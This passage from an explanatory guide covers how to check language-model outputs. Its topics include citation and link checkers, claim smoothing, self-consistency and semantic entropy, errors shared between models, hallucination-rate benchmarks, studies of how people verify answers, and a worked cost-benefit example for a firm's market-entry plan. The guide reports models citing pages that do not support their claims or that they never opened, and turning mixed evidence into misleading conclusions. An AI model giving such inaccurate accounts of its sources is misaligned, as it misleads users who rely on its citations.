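The second step is the easiest to automate. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems. Between 5% and 18% didn't open. A large web archive had no copy of 3% to 13%, so these had probably never existed. When three models from 2025 could use a simple link checker and correct their answers, the share that didn't open fell below 1% (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). The checker couldn't classify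 another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or charged for access.

A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports and used a model judge to compare the reports' claims with the cited pages. The table gives the results for three of the 14 models.

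| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

More searching lowered the share of claims supported by their cited sources. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources wouldn't have noticed the drop.

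Some of the unsupported claims may be true. Others may have been checked against a page that wasn't cited for them, because Onweller and colleagues' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation. The writer may have meant it only for the last sentence.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes in the fourth step. On claims from research reports, *DeepFact* (2026) found that the best traditional fact-checking program was right 58.5% of the time, while a new agent that searches for specific details was right 83.4% of the time. If 20 of a report's 100 claims lacked support, and the agent were equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, it would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 80. General research agents accepted sources that merely shared the claim's subject, a weakness similar to the one Verma found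 in legal citations.

A source can also support a claim only partly. If one survey finds that demand for garden tools is growing around São Paulo and another finds no growth in the south, a report might cite both and conclude that demand in Brazil is growing. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A yes-or-no check could pass the claim because the first survey partly supports it. To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model collect evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents and another look for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 means faithful.

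Singha Roy and colleagues count a conclusion as materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On their largest set of questions, this was true of 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The differences between the systems are more informative than these percentages, which depend on how strict the judge is, because any short conclusion has to leave out some qualifications. One likely cause of misleading conclusions is that models don't always read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

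None of these steps can reveal an omission, because each starts from a claim in the text. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical summaries in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*. Links to the original notes let a doctor check a drug that the summary lists, but not one that it leaves out. In an ongoing study, all eight clinicians interviewed raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

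Checking in the other direction, from the source to the summary, helps when the source is short. The garden-tool firm could list the facts in its contract and look for each one in the summary, though somebody has to decide which facts matter. This would catch a clause that the model read and left out. For a patient with thousands of pages of notes, a search program first chooses which pages the model sees, and it may miss an important one. If someone then lists the facts from those same pages, the check will also miss whatever was on the missing page. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the only complete solution is to read the whole record.

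## Comparing repeated answers and stated confidence

Suppose the garden-tool firm asks a model ten times, each time in a new conversation, what import duty Brazil charges on steel spades. Models choose their words partly at random, so guesses tend to vary between runs, while well-learned facts tend to stay the same. If the model answers 18% every time, it has probably learned that figure, but if it answers 18%, then 12%, then 20%, it is probably guessing. The firm can compare the answers without knowing the right one. At most one of several conflicting figures is right, though all ten answers can still be wrong when they match.

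### Measuring how much the answers vary

The simplest method is a *majority vote*, which researchers have called self-consistency since 2022. The user asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. The share of responses with this answer serves as a measure of confidence.

Majority voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 93%. But if each sample has a 60% chance of being wrong, those majorities are wrong about 75% and 93% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that a tendency toward particular wrong answers explained essentially all the agreement on wrong answers in the open-weight models it covered, though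 not in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

A vote only works if the answers are short enough to count. *SelfCheckGPT*, from 2023, extends the idea to longer texts:

1. The model writes a text, such as a profile of a Brazilian distributor.
2. It writes several more from the same request.
3. A program compares each sentence of the first text with the other texts.
4. It flags sentences that the other texts contradict or don't support.

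If every profile puts the distributor in Curitiba but each gives a different founding year, the sentence with the year gets a flag.

*Semantic entropy*, which researchers developed in 2023 and 2024, measures the spread of meanings. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "18%" and "eighteen per cent" count as one answer. The entropy is

H = − Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If nine of ten answers agree and one differs, H is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3, H is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. A user who checks every answer with an entropy above 0.5 would accept the 9 to 1 split and check the other.

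*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims. It sorts 25 other answers to the same request by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy of those groups. The entropy is 0 when all 25 answers support the claim, but also when all 25 contradict it. SelfCheckGPT would flag a claim that all 25 contradict, because it checks for contradictions as well as spread.

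Variation suggests guessing only when a question has one right answer. Ten market-entry plans could recommend a distributor, online sales or a local office, and all of them could be sensible. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy to measure creativity. On 50 practical problems, the agreement between this measure and people's judgements of which model showed a wider range of ideas had a kappa of 0.56. The firm can still apply these checks to the factual parts of its plan, such as the import duty.

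### Detection with newer models

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2024 finding that semantic entropy could detect some kinds of invented answers, including on questions unlike those used to develop it. Results on newer models are much weaker.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 48% and 62%.

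The main problem was that many wrong answers didn't vary from sample to sample. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions answered incorrectly, which gives an entropy of zero.

The grouping probably hid some of the variation. Pawar and colleagues' software grouped answers by their similarity, as measured by another model, and two financial summaries that differ in one figure can look nearly identical. On a dataset of such summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 49% for GPT-5.4. A version that used the exact degree of similarity between answers scored 75%.

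Some companies also let users see the probability the model assigned to each word. A score based on these probabilities beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets for GPT-5.4, with results from 56% to 81%. But a model can also assign a high probability to every word of a wrong answer. By this score, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers that didn't vary looked less doubtful than the typical right answer.

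Even on multiple-choice questions, high agreement between repeated answers can make a right answer only slightly more likely. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On the science benchmark GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Those high-agreement answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for its majority answers overall. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 64% and 52%.

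Agreement was a better guide on the AIME mathematics problems than on GPQA in all six comparisons. This is probably because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same answer, while GPQA questions have only four options. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from position bias, which a user can reduce by shuffling the options between samples.

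The GPT-4.1 models are old, but the problem may be worse with better models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples than smaller models did, but at least as many that stayed the same. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 10 stable mistakes per 100 answers, and a larger one makes 5 varying and 10 stable mistakes. A check that caught every varying mistake would catch 75% of the small model's mistakes but only a third of the larger model's, though the larger model would still be much more reliable.

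Rephrasing a question can expose some mistakes that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded without changing its meaning from those that recur however the user asks. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", although work on semantic entropy uses that word for mistakes that vary.

### When a second model agrees

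If one model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model might not make it. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has one right and four wrong options. In the first column of the table, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. In the second, both models are wrong on the same 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option as each other on each one.

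| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64% | 70% |
| **Only one right** | 32% | 20% |
| **Both wrong, different answers** | 3% | 0% |
| **Both wrong, same answer** | 1% | 10% |
| **Chance that a shared answer is right** | 98.5% | 87.5% |

When the two models' errors are independent, the second model gives a different answer on 19 of every 20 questions the first gets wrong. That falls to 10 of 20 when they share errors, even though the models agree more often overall.

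*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using published answers from two leaderboards based on MMLU. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on the other, whose questions mostly have more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. If the models in the second column gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, instead of all of them, a shared answer would be right 92% of the time.

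Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. Models from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Errors in MMLU's answer key could explain part of the pattern for accurate models. Two models that answered every question correctly would both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, and they would have given the same answers to those questions.

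Models also share many errors on other datasets. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading model judges from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, if each judge is wrong 8% of the time, two judges are both wrong on about 4.9% of items. When two judges agree, their verdict is right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for one judge alone and more than 99% for two judges with independent errors.

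Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, because the vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. Without an answer key, though, a user wouldn't know which model was best. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that the models collectively know the answers, as the paper concludes.

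Users might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families, such as a Llama with a Qwen. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may gain little. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the second column of the table, ρ is 0.375. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using detectors that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the worked example, that change would raise the chance that a shared answer is right only from 87.7% to 89.3%.

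If the second model were replaced with one that is wrong 10% of the time, and ρ stayed at 0.36, answers the two models agreed on would be right more often, 92.4% of the time. But the new model alone would be right 90% of the time, so agreement would add little.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. A user asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72, then asks separately whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. Half of all the claims tested were false, because each pair of claims had one true and one false. The check misses the error when both models say that 61 is larger and not smaller, because their answers are consistent.

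A second model can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to score each step. It also examines six questions on which four models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in a different format from the key. In another case, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole, while the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. A fifth model might well have followed the per-mole convention too.

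When two models disagree, at least one is wrong and the user knows which question to look into. Agreement helps too, but the user can't tell how much without knowing how often the two models are wrong together on that kind of task.

### Stated confidence and willingness to abstain

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

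Ding compared three measures of GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on 50 GPQA questions. The correlation with being right was 0.31 for agreement between repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. The sample is too small to rank the three measures, and the software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but many tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses none, guessing can only help. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such scoring gives companies a reason to train models to attempt every question. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the chance has to be above about 91%.

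Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, and models can't use tools such as web search. The test includes a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting or a high one.

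| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model can be more accurate than another and still give more wrong answers. In September, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Their hallucination rates were 51% and 15%. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

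| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 63 | 19 | 18 | 23% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 13% |

Astra answered more questions correctly, but it also gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Argon usually declined to answer in such cases. On these figures, Argon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming that declining to answer does the user no harm.

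A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 60% on the remaining 20 gives 12 wrong answers. One that gets 40 right and has a rate of 40% on the remaining 60 gives 24.

The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Between the two measurements, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were too easy for current models, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Faulty questions may have affected Argon's rate more, because a cautious model makes few real mistakes, so a few wrongly marked answers can be a large share of the errors counted against it.

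### Mistakes that never vary

Suppose Brazil changed the duty on steel spades last month, and the model's training data contains only the old rate. The model will probably give that rate in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy is zero and SelfCheckGPT finds no inconsistency. A second model trained on much of the same text will likely give the same rate. Both may state high confidence, and nothing would prompt either to decline to answer.

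If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and 8 of those are mistakes of this kind, a check that rejects the other 12 and accepts every right answer would still be wrong on 8 of the 88 answers it accepts, or 9%. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten wouldn't lower that figure. To catch these mistakes, the firm would have to look up the current tariff.

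## How users check outputs in practice

A user can look up a tariff in a few minutes, but has to decide to do it. People's own accounts of how often they check vary widely. In studies where researchers watched people work, checking often didn't lead to the right answer.

### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, 94% of whom lived in Germany or Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 1.4% said they always verify answers, 94.7% said they sometimes do and 3.9% said they never do.

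The difference between 38% and 1.4% probably comes more from the surveys than from national habits. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking up more information online or talking to someone with expertise. People can more easily say that they always verify answers than that they always take one of these steps. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents also contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verify answers and that they rely on the model's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on outputs without verifying them.

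The Americans most often checked by searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and looking at what other people had written. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the chatbot how confident it was.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi how they recognise made-up answers. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described verification. Among these, 70% involved another source, such as a textbook or the lecturer's slides, and 30% involved questioning the same model again. One student could make several comments, so these percentages don't show how many students used each method.

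In the other 54% of the comments, users judged the answer by its appearance, noting for example that it was illogical, too long or had no sources.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence of what people do, because respondents may forget or describe themselves as more careful than they are. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, acknowledge both problems in their survey at Boston University. Students also got a bonus homework point for taking part, which may have encouraged hasty answers.

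People also can't report mistakes they never noticed. In the German and Swiss survey, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever received a made-up answer. One respondent, after seeing an example in the survey, began to doubt every answer AI had ever given them.

### What prompts a check

The most sensible reason users have for checking an output is that the stakes are high. In the American survey, 38.9% said they double-check answers when the subject is important. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents verified information for university essays but not when a mistake would do no harm.

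Another common reason for checking is that an answer looks odd. Several respondents said they check only when something seems wrong or unclear, or when they have a gut feeling that they should. A third reason is that users don't know enough to judge the answer themselves. One respondent gave all three reasons and was most likely to check when a mistake would matter, when their own knowledge couldn't settle the question and when the answer seemed illogical.

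Checking only the answers that look wrong doesn't work well, because many wrong answers look fine. Warren and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers contained serious mistakes, such as recommending daily watering for the plant or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

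That gap is much smaller than the spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who checks every answer below a cutoff that includes a fifth of the right answers will check only about a quarter of the wrong ones. A single user may do somewhat better, because the ratings came from different people, some of whom rate everything generously.

Whether users are likely to notice a mistake also depends on what they know. A pharmacist would probably question the dose of 500 mg, but most other people would find it plausible. Users who know little about a subject are therefore the least likely to see a reason for an outside check, even though they need one most.

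### What people do when observed

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, watched 22 people answer four yes-or-no health questions each, for a total of 88 sessions. Participants could use a web search, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, or both, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers looked for four verification tactics:

- judging a source by its origin or reputation
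- comparing sources to decide which was better
- looking for agreement between sources
- comparing a finding with what the participant already knew

The correlation between using at least one of these tactics and getting the right answer was practically zero (0.03). But people became much more confident. One question was whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain. Before searching, 59% correctly answered that it doesn't, with an average confidence of 2.1 out of 7. After searching, only 14% got it right, and their average confidence was 5.5.

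This doesn't show that checking is useless. With only 88 sessions, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. People also seem to have checked more on the harder questions, which could hide a benefit. Suppose half the questions are hard, and checking raises the success rate from 20% to 30% on those and from 90% to 100% on the easy ones. If people check three quarters of the hard questions and a quarter of the easy ones, they will be right about 48% of the time when they check and 73% when they don't.

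Many of the checks were also shallow. The most common tactic was judging a source by its origin or reputation, which can take only a glance. In the 17 sessions where people used only the chatbot, just one person checked anything. That person asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and reached the right answer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages people opened to check a chatbot's answers. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer, which was wrong for half of them. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages (those without AI answers) for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened these pages, but people who generally trusted chatbots opened them less.

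People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources are confusing, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot gave the *Anopheles* mosquito. Many websites call the mosquito the deadliest animal, so a quick search seems to confirm the mistake unless the user notices that the question is about one individual animal.

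People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall, but the link was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When that chatbot was wrong, the estimated benefit was much smaller and could have been due to chance. You would expect this if AI tools often make the same mistakes.

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so they showed less over-reliance but more under-reliance. Feeling familiar with a topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. People also accepted more wrong answers from a version of the chatbot that used emojis and a friendly tone, although its factual content was the same.

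In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on people's tendency to verify and reflect on AI outputs. People who scored higher checked more often and in more ways, and they were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. But they may also have known more to begin with, so the result doesn't show how much the checking helped.

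### Aids to checking

Software can help users check an answer by showing where it came from or why it might be right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three such aids in an experiment with 162 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the original article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

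The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original article** | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| **Retrieved paragraphs** | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
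| **Model's explanation** | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the explanation were the fastest, but they missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they accepted nearly all the right answers, and most answers were right. For every 100 answers, showing the explanation instead of the retrieved paragraphs would save about 13 minutes but let through 12 more errors.

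The explanation mostly made people more willing to accept answers. The three groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with scores of about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 on d′, which measures this skill.

The experiment tested particularly one-sided explanations, because the researchers asked the model to justify each answer. Sometimes the model explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model asked to look for errors might be more useful. Irons and colleagues suggest that future studies test explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

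The best aid also depends on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about as accurate with the explanation as with the retrieved paragraphs or the original article. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the original article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. Accuracy with the retrieved paragraphs fell in between, though it may have been as high as with the original article. A user checking a single figure can probably rely on the relevant passage, but it is safer to check a summary against the whole document.

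Statements of confidence from chatbots can also mislead users, though some people want them. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, some answers came with a high-confidence or low-confidence signal, whether or not they were correct. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. The signal affected their ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer.

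### Checking at work

Professionals have more ways to check an output, partly because they can often inspect how the model produced it. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed people with data analysis experience at a large software company. Some checks focused on the data and others on the procedure. The study also distinguishes noticing a possible error from confirming it.

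If a report shows sales of $2 million for a company that usually sells $1 million, an analyst will notice from the total alone that something is wrong. To confirm the error, they might read the code that produced the report and find that it counted every sale twice. If the code double-counted only 3% of the sales, the total would look normal, and the analyst would probably find the error only by reading the code or comparing the total with another record.

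Programmers can run what the model writes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who asked Claude for web application code, checked that it ran without errors, and then watched how it behaved. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students ran code and then read it line by line. Reading line by line is worthwhile for important code because METR's study of project maintainers showed that code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use.

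Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people from several countries who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically about 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting goals and improving the request, as well as checking the output.

Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance to 43%. Confidence in their own ability to do the task had the opposite effect, and one extra point would raise a 60% chance to 66%.

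This doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people careless, because it makes sense to check less when the AI is reliable, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were correct. The second result is more worrying, because someone who can't do a task without AI will also have trouble noticing its mistakes. Fifty-eight participants said they found it difficult to inspect the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject.

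Others could have checked but had little reason to. Forty-four participants mentioned a lack of time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job. Another participant, who wrote marketing campaigns, left the checking to colleagues. This can work well if the colleagues know that nobody has checked the text yet.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if the losses it prevents are, on average, larger than its cost. The average saving is

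p × r × L − C − (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, r is the check's recall, L is the loss avoided by finding an error, C is the cost of the check, f is its false-alarm rate and F is the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an output has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost $1,000. A check that costs $40 and finds 60% of errors prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $1,000 = $60, so it saves $20 before counting false alarms. If the check also flags 10% of correct outputs, and each false alarm wastes $50 of work, the saving falls to $15.50.

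If the chance of an error is only 3%, the check prevents an average loss of $18 but costs $40, so the user loses $22, even before counting the cost of false alarms. The check would pay only if the error cost more than about $2,200 or the check cost less than $18. But the same check can be worth doing at a much smaller chance of error if the error would be more expensive. With a 0.1% chance of an error that would cost $100,000, the check again saves $20 on average.

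Users can also apply this rule to decide when to stop checking. If an output with a 10% chance of error passes the first check, its chance of error falls to about 4.3%. A second $40 check that is equally good at finding the remaining errors would prevent an average loss of about $26, which is less than it costs. A cheaper check, or one that finds different kinds of errors, might still be worthwhile.

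For a novel task, the user usually doesn't know p, but they can calculate the value above which checking is worthwhile. Ignoring false alarms, this is C / (r × L), or 6.7% in the first example. The user then only has to judge whether the chance of error is above or below that value, which is easier than estimating p exactly.

### Checking the market-entry plan

The garden-tool firm can check much of its plan for Brazil even though it has no reference answer. It makes sense to start with cheap checks that could rule the plan out, because if one does, the firm won't have to pay for the expensive ones.

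The plan recommends selling through a distributor and forecasts sales of 20,000 spades in the first year. The firm receives 84 reais for each spade and pays 60 to make and import it and 4 to ship it. Other costs come to 352,000 reais, and the plan predicts a profit of 80,000.

Before reading the plan, the firm should write down what would make it unacceptable, such as a likely loss of more than 100,000 reais or no sales before October. This makes it harder to lower the standard to suit the plan. If the original request left out these limits, the firm should add them and ask for a new plan.

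Next, the firm can check the arithmetic and whether the sections agree. A spreadsheet shows that the plan includes shipping for only 12,000 of the 20,000 spades. Shipping the other 8,000 costs 32,000 reais, which reduces the predicted profit to 48,000. Finding this error takes perhaps half an hour and requires no knowledge of Brazil.

The same spreadsheet shows which facts are most important to check. Each spade now contributes 20 reais towards the other costs, so the firm must sell 17,600 to break even. The plan assumes an import duty of 12% on a value of 50 reais per spade. If the duty were 18%, each spade would cost 3 reais more, and the firm would lose 12,000 reais instead of making 48,000. A mistake of 2,000 reais in the cost of a trade fair would hardly matter.

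Someone should therefore look up the duty in the official tariff rather than rely on a model's explanation, which could repeat the plan's mistake and make it more convincing. They should also confirm that the recommended distributor exists and sells garden tools.

If the duty is correct, the firm can ask another model to search the plan for specific errors and omissions. Suppose it reports 12 problems, and four are real. The most serious is that the distributor pays on delivery in the budget but after 90 days in the section on risks. With 90-day payment and sales spread evenly over the year, the distributor would owe the firm about 414,000 reais at any time, so the firm could run out of cash to pay its suppliers even if the plan is profitable.

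The firm can also ask a different model for a plan without showing it the first one. If both plans recommend a distributor, their agreement is only weak support for using one. But if the second plan forecasts sales of 9,000 spades, about half of what the firm needs to break even, the firm knows it can't rely on either forecast without better evidence.

At this point it is worth paying someone who has sold tools in Brazil to review the plan. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan still has a flaw that would cost 300,000 reais, and an adviser who charges 5,000 would find half of such flaws. The advice would save an average of 40,000 reais after the fee, and it would be worth the fee if the chance of a flaw was above about 3.3%. The firm should ask the adviser what is missing from the plan before mentioning its own concerns, so that those concerns don't limit what the adviser looks for.

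Finally, the firm can reduce the cost of any remaining mistakes by sending 1,000 spades before it commits to 20,000. This would test the import paperwork, the price and whether the distributor pays on time. It would be weaker evidence of how many spades the firm could sell in a year, since shops might order once to try the product and never order again.

After all these checks, the annual sales forecast would still be largely a guess. The firm would have checked whether this plan could work, but not whether selling online would have earned more. The model, the critic and the adviser could all have overlooked the same problem, such as a competitor about to cut its prices. After two years the firm would know how much money it had made, but not how well another plan would have done.
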